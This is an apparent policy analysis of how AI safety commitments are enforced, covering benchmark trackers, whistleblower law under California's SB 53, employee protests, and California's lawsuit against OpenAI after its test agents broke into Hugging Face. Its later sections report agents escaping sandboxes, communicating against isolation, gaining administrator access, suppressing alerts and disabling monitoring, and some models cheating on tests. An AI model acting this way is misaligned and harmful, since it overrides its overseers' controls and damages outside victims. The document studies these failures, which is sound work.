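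Raters can test the models themselves instead of relying on documents. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8 percent of tests, compared with 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In tests with hidden malicious instructions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, failing 2.3 percent of the time, while an open Nvidia model failed 94.3 percent of the time.

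Customers have more reason to act on these results than on a grade for a framework, because a model that obeys hidden instructions could damage their business. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Gray Swan is developing other benchmarks with Nvidia.

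Testing a released model can't show whether its developer kept a promise about internal conduct, such as finishing safety tests before staff began using the model. Raters would need access to the company or a source inside it. Congress is considering three bills that would create a federal regulator to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. Until someone with inside access publishes their findings, ratings of internal conduct will depend on what companies and their employees choose to disclose.

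## Employees as witnesses and critics of their own companies

If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, an outside rater can read the promise, but the developer's staff can also see how managers apply the word. Suppose testers try three filters for questions about biological weapons, and managers choose the weakest because the strictest would delay a launch by a month. The filter may look reasonable to an outside expert, and the published promise stays the same. But the testers know that a stronger filter was available and why managers rejected it, so they can tell better than a judge or a customer whether managers misjudged the risk honestly or because it suited them.

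Employees can object before a release, when the company can still easily change its decision. They can also report the decision to directors or a public authority, describe it to a journalist, or leave and take scarce skills with them.

Few employees see enough to act as witnesses. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may not know whether the company is following its framework. And if only a dozen people took part in a decision, the company can easily guess which of them talked about it.

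### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, measured how often employees bring misconduct to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and narrowed them to 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's board or management.

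| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Nearest equivalent for an AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Staff who test models or build safeguards |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | None while the developer's shares aren't publicly traded |
| Financial analysts | About 14% | Groups that rate safety practices |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Officials in California and the European Union |
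| The press | 13% | The press |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Outside reviewers, if the developer hires any |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% | California's Attorney General |
| Shareholders | 3% | Investors |
| Law firms | 3% | Few, since private parties can't sue over a breach of SB 53 |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, though no group dominated. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to employees' easier access to information. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, while a short seller has to search for it.

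Short sellers, analysts and auditors together exposed nearly two fifths of these frauds. AI safety has only weak equivalents of them, so employees may matter more at an AI developer than they did at these companies. But an employee who finds a weak safeguard has to argue that it wasn't "appropriate", which is less clear-cut than showing that accounts are false.

Financial rewards also made employees more likely to expose fraud. A US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, and the successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no such reward.

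Employees who exposed a fraud often suffered for it. They withheld their names in 45 percent of the cases they exposed. In 82 percent of the cases with named employees, the employee claimed to have lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Congress gave corporate whistleblowers new legal protection in 2002, after the Enron scandal, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. Their sample ended only two years later, so the result isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to expect too much from legal protection alone.

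The study probably undercounts what employees do. It leaves out problems that staff persuaded a company to fix before anyone outside heard of them, and it credits the press with any story that began with a secret tip from an employee.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to her report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the agreement banned them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars.

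Sam Altman apologized the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not if people refused to sign. He also said he hadn't known about the provision, but former employees and leaked documents then cast doubt on this. According to Gizmodo, the documents showed that senior executives had approved the restrictive terms. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity.

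Informal pressure worked within days here because the case had two features that most safety disputes lack. First, the agreement was explicit, so nobody had to argue about what it meant once Piper had seen it. Second, it wronged OpenAI's own staff. The share-price studies found that companies suffer most when they mistreat people who deal with them, and an AI developer that threatens to cancel earned pay will find it harder to hire. A California employment lawyer who spoke to Vox called the threat "egregious and unusual".

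OpenAI's decision to give up a threat against its former staff may have helped enforce safety commitments, because people who had seen the work had less to lose by talking about it. The decision did not itself apply any commitment more strictly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly, declined to accept extra confidentiality obligations when he left. Under the terms Piper described, he could have lost his equity for refusing.

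### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 amended California's Labor Code to protect some employees of frontier developers. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a *covered employee* as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities should qualify, but a product engineer who happens to see the test results may not.

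The text that FindLaw reproduces prohibits a developer from punishing a covered employee for certain disclosures, or from using a contract or policy to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals one of two things:

- a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk
- a violation of SB 53, which includes a failure to follow the legally required framework

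The employee may take this information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, watchdog groups, and the Office of Emergency Services, although the office accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* adds that the Act doesn't specify which federal agencies count, whether a member of Congress does, or whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one.

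Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. This could get a concern past a manager who would rather ignore it. However, the officers and directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

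If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue. Suppose a developer dismisses a tester after she told the Attorney General about a skipped evaluation. She need only show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. While the case is pending, a judge can order temporary relief, and when deciding whether to do so must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, and if she wins, the developer may have to pay her legal fees.

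Legislators removed contractors from these protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal among changes that answered opponents' concerns. The section doesn't protect a freelance tester or an employee of an outside evaluation company, though either may see how a developer applied the word "appropriate". It also doesn't mention former employees.

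### Reporting a breach of a vague clause

An employee has to prove only that she had reasonable cause to believe the developer broke its framework, not that it actually did, so vague wording doesn't automatically remove her protection. But the developer could argue that nobody could reasonably see a breach in a clause that leaves the decision to the company. She would have a better answer if she could point to something definite, such as the developer's own experts having called the safeguard inadequate.

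The answers below follow from the wording of the statute, and a court could interpret it differently.

| Who reports, and what | To whom | Does SB 53's employee section protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety tester reports that the developer missed a deadline in its legal framework | Attorney General | Yes |
| A safety tester thinks the safeguards aren't "appropriate" | Her manager | Only if she has reasonable grounds for thinking so |
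| A safety tester reports that a model could soon help someone make a pathogen, though the developer has broken no rule | Attorney General | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial |
| A safety tester reports a breach of a voluntary policy | Attorney General | Only if it also reveals such a danger or a violation of SB 53 |
| A product engineer reports any of these | Attorney General | Probably not, though California's general whistleblower law protects reports of legal violations |
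| A safety tester describes the weak safeguards | A newspaper | No |

The fourth row matters because OpenAI and Anthropic make many of their more specific promises in voluntary documents. An employee who reports a broken promise may not be able to point to a danger either, since a company can break a promise by skipping a test without creating a specific and substantial danger.

The Act may also leave some honest but mistaken employees unprotected. They can use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation covers them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. On a strict reading, a tester who sincerely but unreasonably thought a safeguard inadequate could use the channel, but would have no protection under this section if the company identified her.

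Whistleblower reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law, as are developers' incident reports. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of the employee reports he has reviewed, without identifying details. Unless he sues or someone leaks an employee's report, customers and job applicants may never learn which developer's staff complained.

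### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026), and more people signed later. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then exceed people's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

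In the open letter, employees asked for preparations for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording because people could sign without agreeing on how severe the risk was or whether the time to act had come. Some news coverage left out this distinction, as in the title of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

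The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI as saying the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". Anthropic said its own research on AI systems that improve themselves pointed to the same need. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold.

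The letter doesn't mention the companies' safety frameworks or accuse any company of breaking one. An employee risks little by signing a statement alongside her chief executive, so the more than 1,100 signatures are poor evidence of how many people would oppose their employer over a weak safeguard. Some of the personal comments were blunter. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with the pace of development.

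The letter could still affect safety commitments in two ways. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Employees who know that many colleagues share their concern may be more willing to raise it. The tools requested in the letter could also reduce G, the gain from breaking a promise. If every developer had to slow down together, each would gain less by cutting short its own safety work, so a smaller reputational penalty would deter it from doing so.

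### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Six weeks later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

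Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also said private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

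Few ratings or news stories about AI safety have reached as many people as Coxon's posts. But he gave his audience nothing to compare with Anthropic's commitments. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would later have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process".

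Coxon's resignation is evidence that an employee can attract enormous attention, but only weak evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its word. Hubinger's reply may be more useful to someone judging a hedged commitment, because he was describing the state of work he leads. Anthropic committed that same month to bring in outside evaluators, but the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon influenced the decision, because the company was also dealing with the consequences of its models' unauthorized access to outside computer systems.

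### Why employees may stay silent

Coxon had less to lose than most of his colleagues. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees have to stay for six before any equity vests. He gave up his unvested equity by leaving, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Equity can discourage people from objecting even when nobody threatens to take it away. If a delayed launch cut a company's value by a tenth, an employee with $3 million in shares would lose $300,000 on paper. Senior staff usually hold the most shares and have the most influence over whether to delay.

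Anthropic appears to recognize that employees' financial stake in the company can conflict with its mission. Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic's job interviews include a question about putting the mission ahead of the company's future share price. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. But interviewers can't tell from an answer what the applicant would do several years later with millions of dollars at stake.

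The applicant spoke anonymously for fear of hurting their job prospects. SB 53 can make it expensive to dismiss a covered employee for a protected report, but it can't make a rival developer hire that employee afterwards. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a specialist known for complaining may have few other places to work.

Confidentiality also limits what employees can disclose. SB 53 overrides agreements that would stop covered employees from going to the Attorney General, but it doesn't give them a general right to publish a model's test results. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the results might help someone build a weapon or steal a model. But it leaves officials and managers as the people to whom employees can most safely give detailed evidence, while customers, investors and future colleagues hear only general warnings.

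People may also stay because they are loyal or think leaving would do harm. In Stanciuc's account of Coxon's argument, researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Someone who believes this may accept a weak safeguard at a company she trusts rather than strengthen a rival she trusts less. Resignations can make the problem worse over time, since the staff most likely to object are also most likely to leave.

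Finally, an employee may doubt that a report would change anything. SB 53's monthly updates could help by showing them that someone is investigating. But the company can answer any complaint about a hedged commitment by explaining why it considers the safeguard good enough.

### Have employees made a company apply a safety commitment more strictly?

None of the three disputes above is an example. The 2024 revelations changed OpenAI's exit terms, the July letter asked for government action, and Coxon did not allege a breach. Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's teams built its protections against chemical and biological misuse comes closer, but those teams didn't have to force the goal on their leaders.

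Outsiders would struggle to recognize a case where employees succeeded. If testers persuaded their managers to choose the strictest of three filters, the company would release its model a month later with the word "appropriate" still in its framework, and nobody would have a reason to write about it. Employees may have their greatest effect on hedged commitments in internal discussions like this, but outsiders can't tell from the public record how often that happens.

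An outside reviewer could uncover some of this. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about compliance problems they haven't shared with senior management. But staff may hold back if they think the company will find out what they said. A reviewer hired by the developer also has reasons to keep quiet. In the fraud study, half the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 percent when someone else exposed it. Employees would have more reason to confide in a reviewer the developer couldn't replace.

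## OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack: from public pressure to a lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The earlier disputes had mostly interested people who follow AI safety closely, but this one had a victim and drew a much larger reaction. Outside researchers, state officials and the national press investigated. OpenAI changed several of its practices, and on November 16 California sued. The state argues that some very general safety assurances were deceptive, so the case could show whether a court will enforce wording as vague as that in many safety frameworks.

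### Who learned what, and from whom

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with a test. Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it realized it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

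The public found out about the attack because the victim was a technology company that could detect it and was willing to publicize it. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI's models had already accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

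In August, a coalition of state attorneys general warned Sam Altman in a letter that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, "based on facts already in the public record" (City & State PA, 2026). On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, published their own findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

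California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and demanded information by subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI then admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* gives the public figure as 27. If that is right, the public knew about roughly a third of the cases. IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

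### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the attack did not clearly fit any of them. Nobody had stolen or tampered with OpenAI's model weights, and nobody reported harm on the scale the Act calls catastrophic. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the Act counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

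The fourth kind, which comes closest, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this behavior. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED concludes that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The exception may be narrower than that, since a test of hacking ability isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the state would still have had to show both the deception and the increase in catastrophic risk.

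The public would not have seen a report in any case, because the office keeps such reports confidential. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which requires a hacked company to disclose the breach. No equivalent law required the developer whose models did the hacking to announce it publicly. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the Act strong but that the work wasn't finished.

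### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI responded with pauses, new safeguards, political proposals and a product delay. It had several reasons to act at once, so the timing of a measure alone is weak evidence of which reason mattered most.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Security concerns explain these pauses well, because training runs capable agents in environments like the one they had just escaped from. OpenAI also had a legal reason to pause, since continuing despite a known weakness would look reckless in court.

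A comparison with Anthropic also suggests that security concerns influenced OpenAI. Anthropic had discovered that its own models had accessed outside systems without permission, and in August it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It took a step similar to OpenAI's even though it had attracted less public anger.

In late September, OpenAI announced a second, broader pause covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, this followed a September 20 incident in which an agent got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI was responding to a new failure of its controls, so security is again the best explanation for the pause. Other reports linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, which would make it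 more likely that public and official pressure played a part.

The new safeguards included tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on stopping misaligned behaviour quickly. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Some staff had therefore recognized the need before July, but it took the attack to make the company act. Publicity may have helped those researchers persuade the company, as news of rivals' data breaches helped privacy officers. But OpenAI would have had good reason to improve its monitoring even if the attack had stayed secret. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

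Constantin reported that OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request could win goodwill from officials who were deciding how to respond to the attack. It could also help OpenAI commercially, because a stricter law would bind its rivals too. OpenAI might prefer a clear reporting duty to the risk of deception lawsuits over general statements. But the request didn't commit OpenAI to behave differently before the law changed.

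Pressure from a rival is easiest to see in OpenAI's pledge on outside evaluators. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to do this without waiting for others, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would match it. OpenAI would probably not have chosen that measure that week if it had acted only on its own view of what was safe. By then Bonta had opened his investigation, so a promise of outside scrutiny could also help OpenAI with regulators. Making the pledge required little of OpenAI, and its value depends on what the evaluators can see, whether they can publish it, and whether OpenAI can dismiss them.

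Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more expensive. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made the decision mainly to win praise, since the public learned of it from a newspaper. The tests gave OpenAI a safety reason, but it still had to decide how much unreliability was too much. The attack had made that judgement riskier, because if a newly released model had attacked somebody two months after OpenAI called the first attack a "warning shot", the company would have struggled to defend itself to customers or a judge.

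OpenAI may have applied a vague standard more strictly because it expected outsiders to punish another failure. Its internal discussions would show whether, before July, it would have released a model with the same test results. The delay was limited, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the models in Gray Swan's public tests by December.

### What California alleges

Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC. The first of its two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents access other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is *public nuisance*, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable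 number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

In the complaint, Bonta's office describes several assurances it considers misleading. The first column gives the state's summary of them, so a court would have to look at OpenAI's own wording.

| Alleged assurance | What the state alleges | How a court could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI used "appropriate safeguards" throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments and training | Against an outside standard, or OpenAI's own policies |
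| It had "robust monitoring" of its models | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Against what its own researchers thought necessary |
| It ran experiments under "strict control and with constant oversight" | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | By looking for gaps in the oversight |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from escaping and causing damage | Agents reached the internet and attacked others | By establishing whether they escaped and how |

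OpenAI can answer part of the first allegation. According to KQED, the company turned off its models' usual filters to measure accurately how well they could hack. A safety test can require this, so the stronger criticism is that OpenAI ran the test in an environment that couldn't contain the models.

California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI that would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants restitution, any profits that OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation.

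The penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a much larger sum. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties were that large because the trial judge had counted a very large number of separate communications.

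The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Neither the title page nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53, and neither of the state's two claims is a direct claim for breach of that Act. The state could in principle use SB 53 indirectly, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's adherence duty.

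Bonta doesn't explain this choice in the complaint's opening, but the older Unfair Competition Law has clear advantages for him. Under SB 53, he would have to prove that OpenAI broke the text of its legal framework, much of which leaves the decision to the company. SB 53 also excuses misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead.

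Bonta may also have had leverage from an earlier agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that he signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement reportedly included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. If so, OpenAI had already made some promises directly to an official who could enforce them.

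Suing also risked hurting the state's finances. According to the Los Angeles Times, California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and budget projections showed that this money had helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Suing a company that important is a more serious penalty than signing a critical letter.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem every major AI developer had found. He told the Associated Press that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office.

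Anthropic and Meta have disclosed unauthorized hacking by their own systems, which supports part of this reply. The reply would help OpenAI most if a court compared its safeguards with normal industry practice. It would help less against the deception claim, because a company can mislead people about a problem that its rivals share. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, so OpenAI may simply be the first company he has sued.

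No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed the suit. He repeated them in his newsletter on November 22, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no further step in the case.

### When a vague assurance counts as deception

Courts applying the fraudulent-practices part of the Unfair Competition Law ask whether a statement is likely to deceive a reasonable member of the public. The Attorney General doesn't need to find a customer who believed the statement and lost money. A true statement can also break the law if it leaves a misleading impression.

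Companies usually defend a general claim as *puffery*, a boast too vague for any reasonable person to rely on. In a 2003 case against the satellite television company EchoStar, a California appeals court treated "crystal clear" pictures and "CD-quality" sound as puffery. It let the claims about EchoStar's advertised 50 channels and seven-day programme guide go forward because customers could check whether they had received them.

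A federal judge drew a similar distinction in a case about computer security. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused the software company SolarWinds of misleading investors before a major cyberattack. In 2024, the judge dismissed the claims about general assurances in press releases and blog posts, but allowed the claims about a "security statement" on the company's website, which described specific practices such as access controls and password rules. The Commission dropped the case in 2025 without proving the remaining claims.

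If a California judge follows this approach, "appropriate safeguards" will be the weakest part of the state's deception claim and "constant oversight" one of the strongest, provided OpenAI said something that definite. Hedging its safety promises therefore protects a company from much of deception law, as well as from a duty to follow its framework.

However, courts don't always judge a vague phrase in isolation. In 2008, a federal appeals court applied California law to Gerber's "Fruit Juice Snacks" for toddlers. Gerber had called them "nutritious", which the judges thought might be puffery by itself. But the packaging also showed fruit whose juice the snacks didn't contain, and the judges considered how the word added to the overall impression. Bonta could similarly argue that "appropriate safeguards" meant something more definite to people who had also read about constant oversight and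 secure test environments.

A statement of opinion can also mislead. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case, the US Supreme Court reasoned that a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful could mislead investors if it had never consulted a lawyer, because investors would normally assume that the belief had some reasonable basis. *Omnicare* doesn't govern California's case, but its reasoning fits hedged safety commitments. A developer that calls its safeguards appropriate implies that somebody competent has assessed them. If its own experts had called the monitoring inadequate, the developer could mislead people by leaving that out, even though "appropriate" has no fixed meaning.

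California has recently challenged another company's general assurance. In May 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued the former 23andMe, a genetic testing company, over a 2023 data breach. His office alleges that the company misled customers by claiming its security met the highest industry standards, according to the news page that carries *Attorney General Bonta Secures $4.6 Million Settlement* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission had used similar reasoning in its privacy cases. But a court can compare a company's security with the industry standards the company mentions, and data security has had far longer than AI safety to develop such standards.

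Florida made a broader claim in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous advice. Florida can point to users who allegedly suffered harm. California may find it harder to show that its residents cared about OpenAI's statements on internal testing. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT for help with letters might never have read those statements, or might have subscribed anyway.

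The nuisance claim avoids that difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to have believed a promise. It also fits harm to outsiders better. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. A judge would still have to decide whether that reasoning extends to testing software, but OpenAI couldn't avoid the claim by making its assurances vaguer.

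### How public scrutiny became evidence

Bonta's lawyers relied heavily on material that others had already published. KPBS reports that they drew on OpenAI's disclosures and cited incidents discovered by outside researchers. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which matches the number METR published in August. The state also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

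The state also uses OpenAI's public warnings to argue that the attack was foreseeable. It notes that the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also cites an October report in which OpenAI said its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. OpenAI can use the same warnings in its defence, by arguing that it hasn't misled anyone about its models' dangers because it has said so much about them.

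Informal scrutiny also gave officials a reason to investigate. The attorneys general who wrote to Altman in August relied on public facts, and Bonta's investigation then uncovered the figure of more than 80 losses of control. The public, customers and employees learned that figure from his complaint. Under the theory of braiding, enforceable duties to share information help people punish misconduct informally. Here publicity also helped formal enforcement, because it helped a state start a case that gave the public new information.

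The process remains slow and incomplete. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the state could obtain internal messages about which safeguards staff considered adequate. A settlement before then might keep those messages secret.

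Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Some OpenAI employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents could do so under SB 53's protections, even though the state isn't suing directly under that law. KPBS reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

### Why companies may disclose less after the lawsuit

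In its complaint, the state used OpenAI's published reports on its failures against the company. Other AI developers may conclude that disclosure invites a lawsuit and keep quiet about future incidents. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests, and that other companies' silence didn't mean nothing similar had happened to them.

Under California's rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been careless before it. Otherwise, a company might leave a dangerous machine unrepaired for fear of seeming to admit fault. Federal courts have a similar rule but have often refused to extend it to reports on what went wrong. An AI developer could therefore have better legal protection for installing a new monitoring system than for publishing an explanation of why the old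 one failed.

Under the earlier formula, a lawsuit could weaken a promise by discouraging disclosure. A developer keeps its promise if G ≤ pqR + psF, where p is the chance of discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that G is $50 million, R is $400 million, p is 0.5, and q is 0.3. The expected reputational penalty is then $60 million, so the developer keeps its promise. A lawsuit that has a 0.3 chance of success after discovery and would cost the developer $100 million adds $15 million to the expected penalty. But if fear of the lawsuit makes the developer disclose less, and p falls to 0.3, the combined penalty drops to $45 million. That is less than G, so the developer breaks its promise even though it now faces a legal penalty as well.

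Staying silent about an incident is also risky, because the victims may disclose it. Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI did. The state argues that OpenAI's lack of transparency is part of the problem, so a company that hides an incident could face a stronger case once someone discovers it. OpenAI had not made public the most damaging figure in the complaint, the 80 losses of control. A competent lawyer might therefore advise a company to disclose an incident quickly but make fewer general claims about its safeguards. Incident reports are far more useful to the public than claims of "robust monitoring" on company websites.

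A legal duty to report incidents would make it harder for companies to keep them quiet. But under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may share reports with other state agencies, possibly including the Attorney General's office, so a developer would still have a reason to interpret the duty narrowly.

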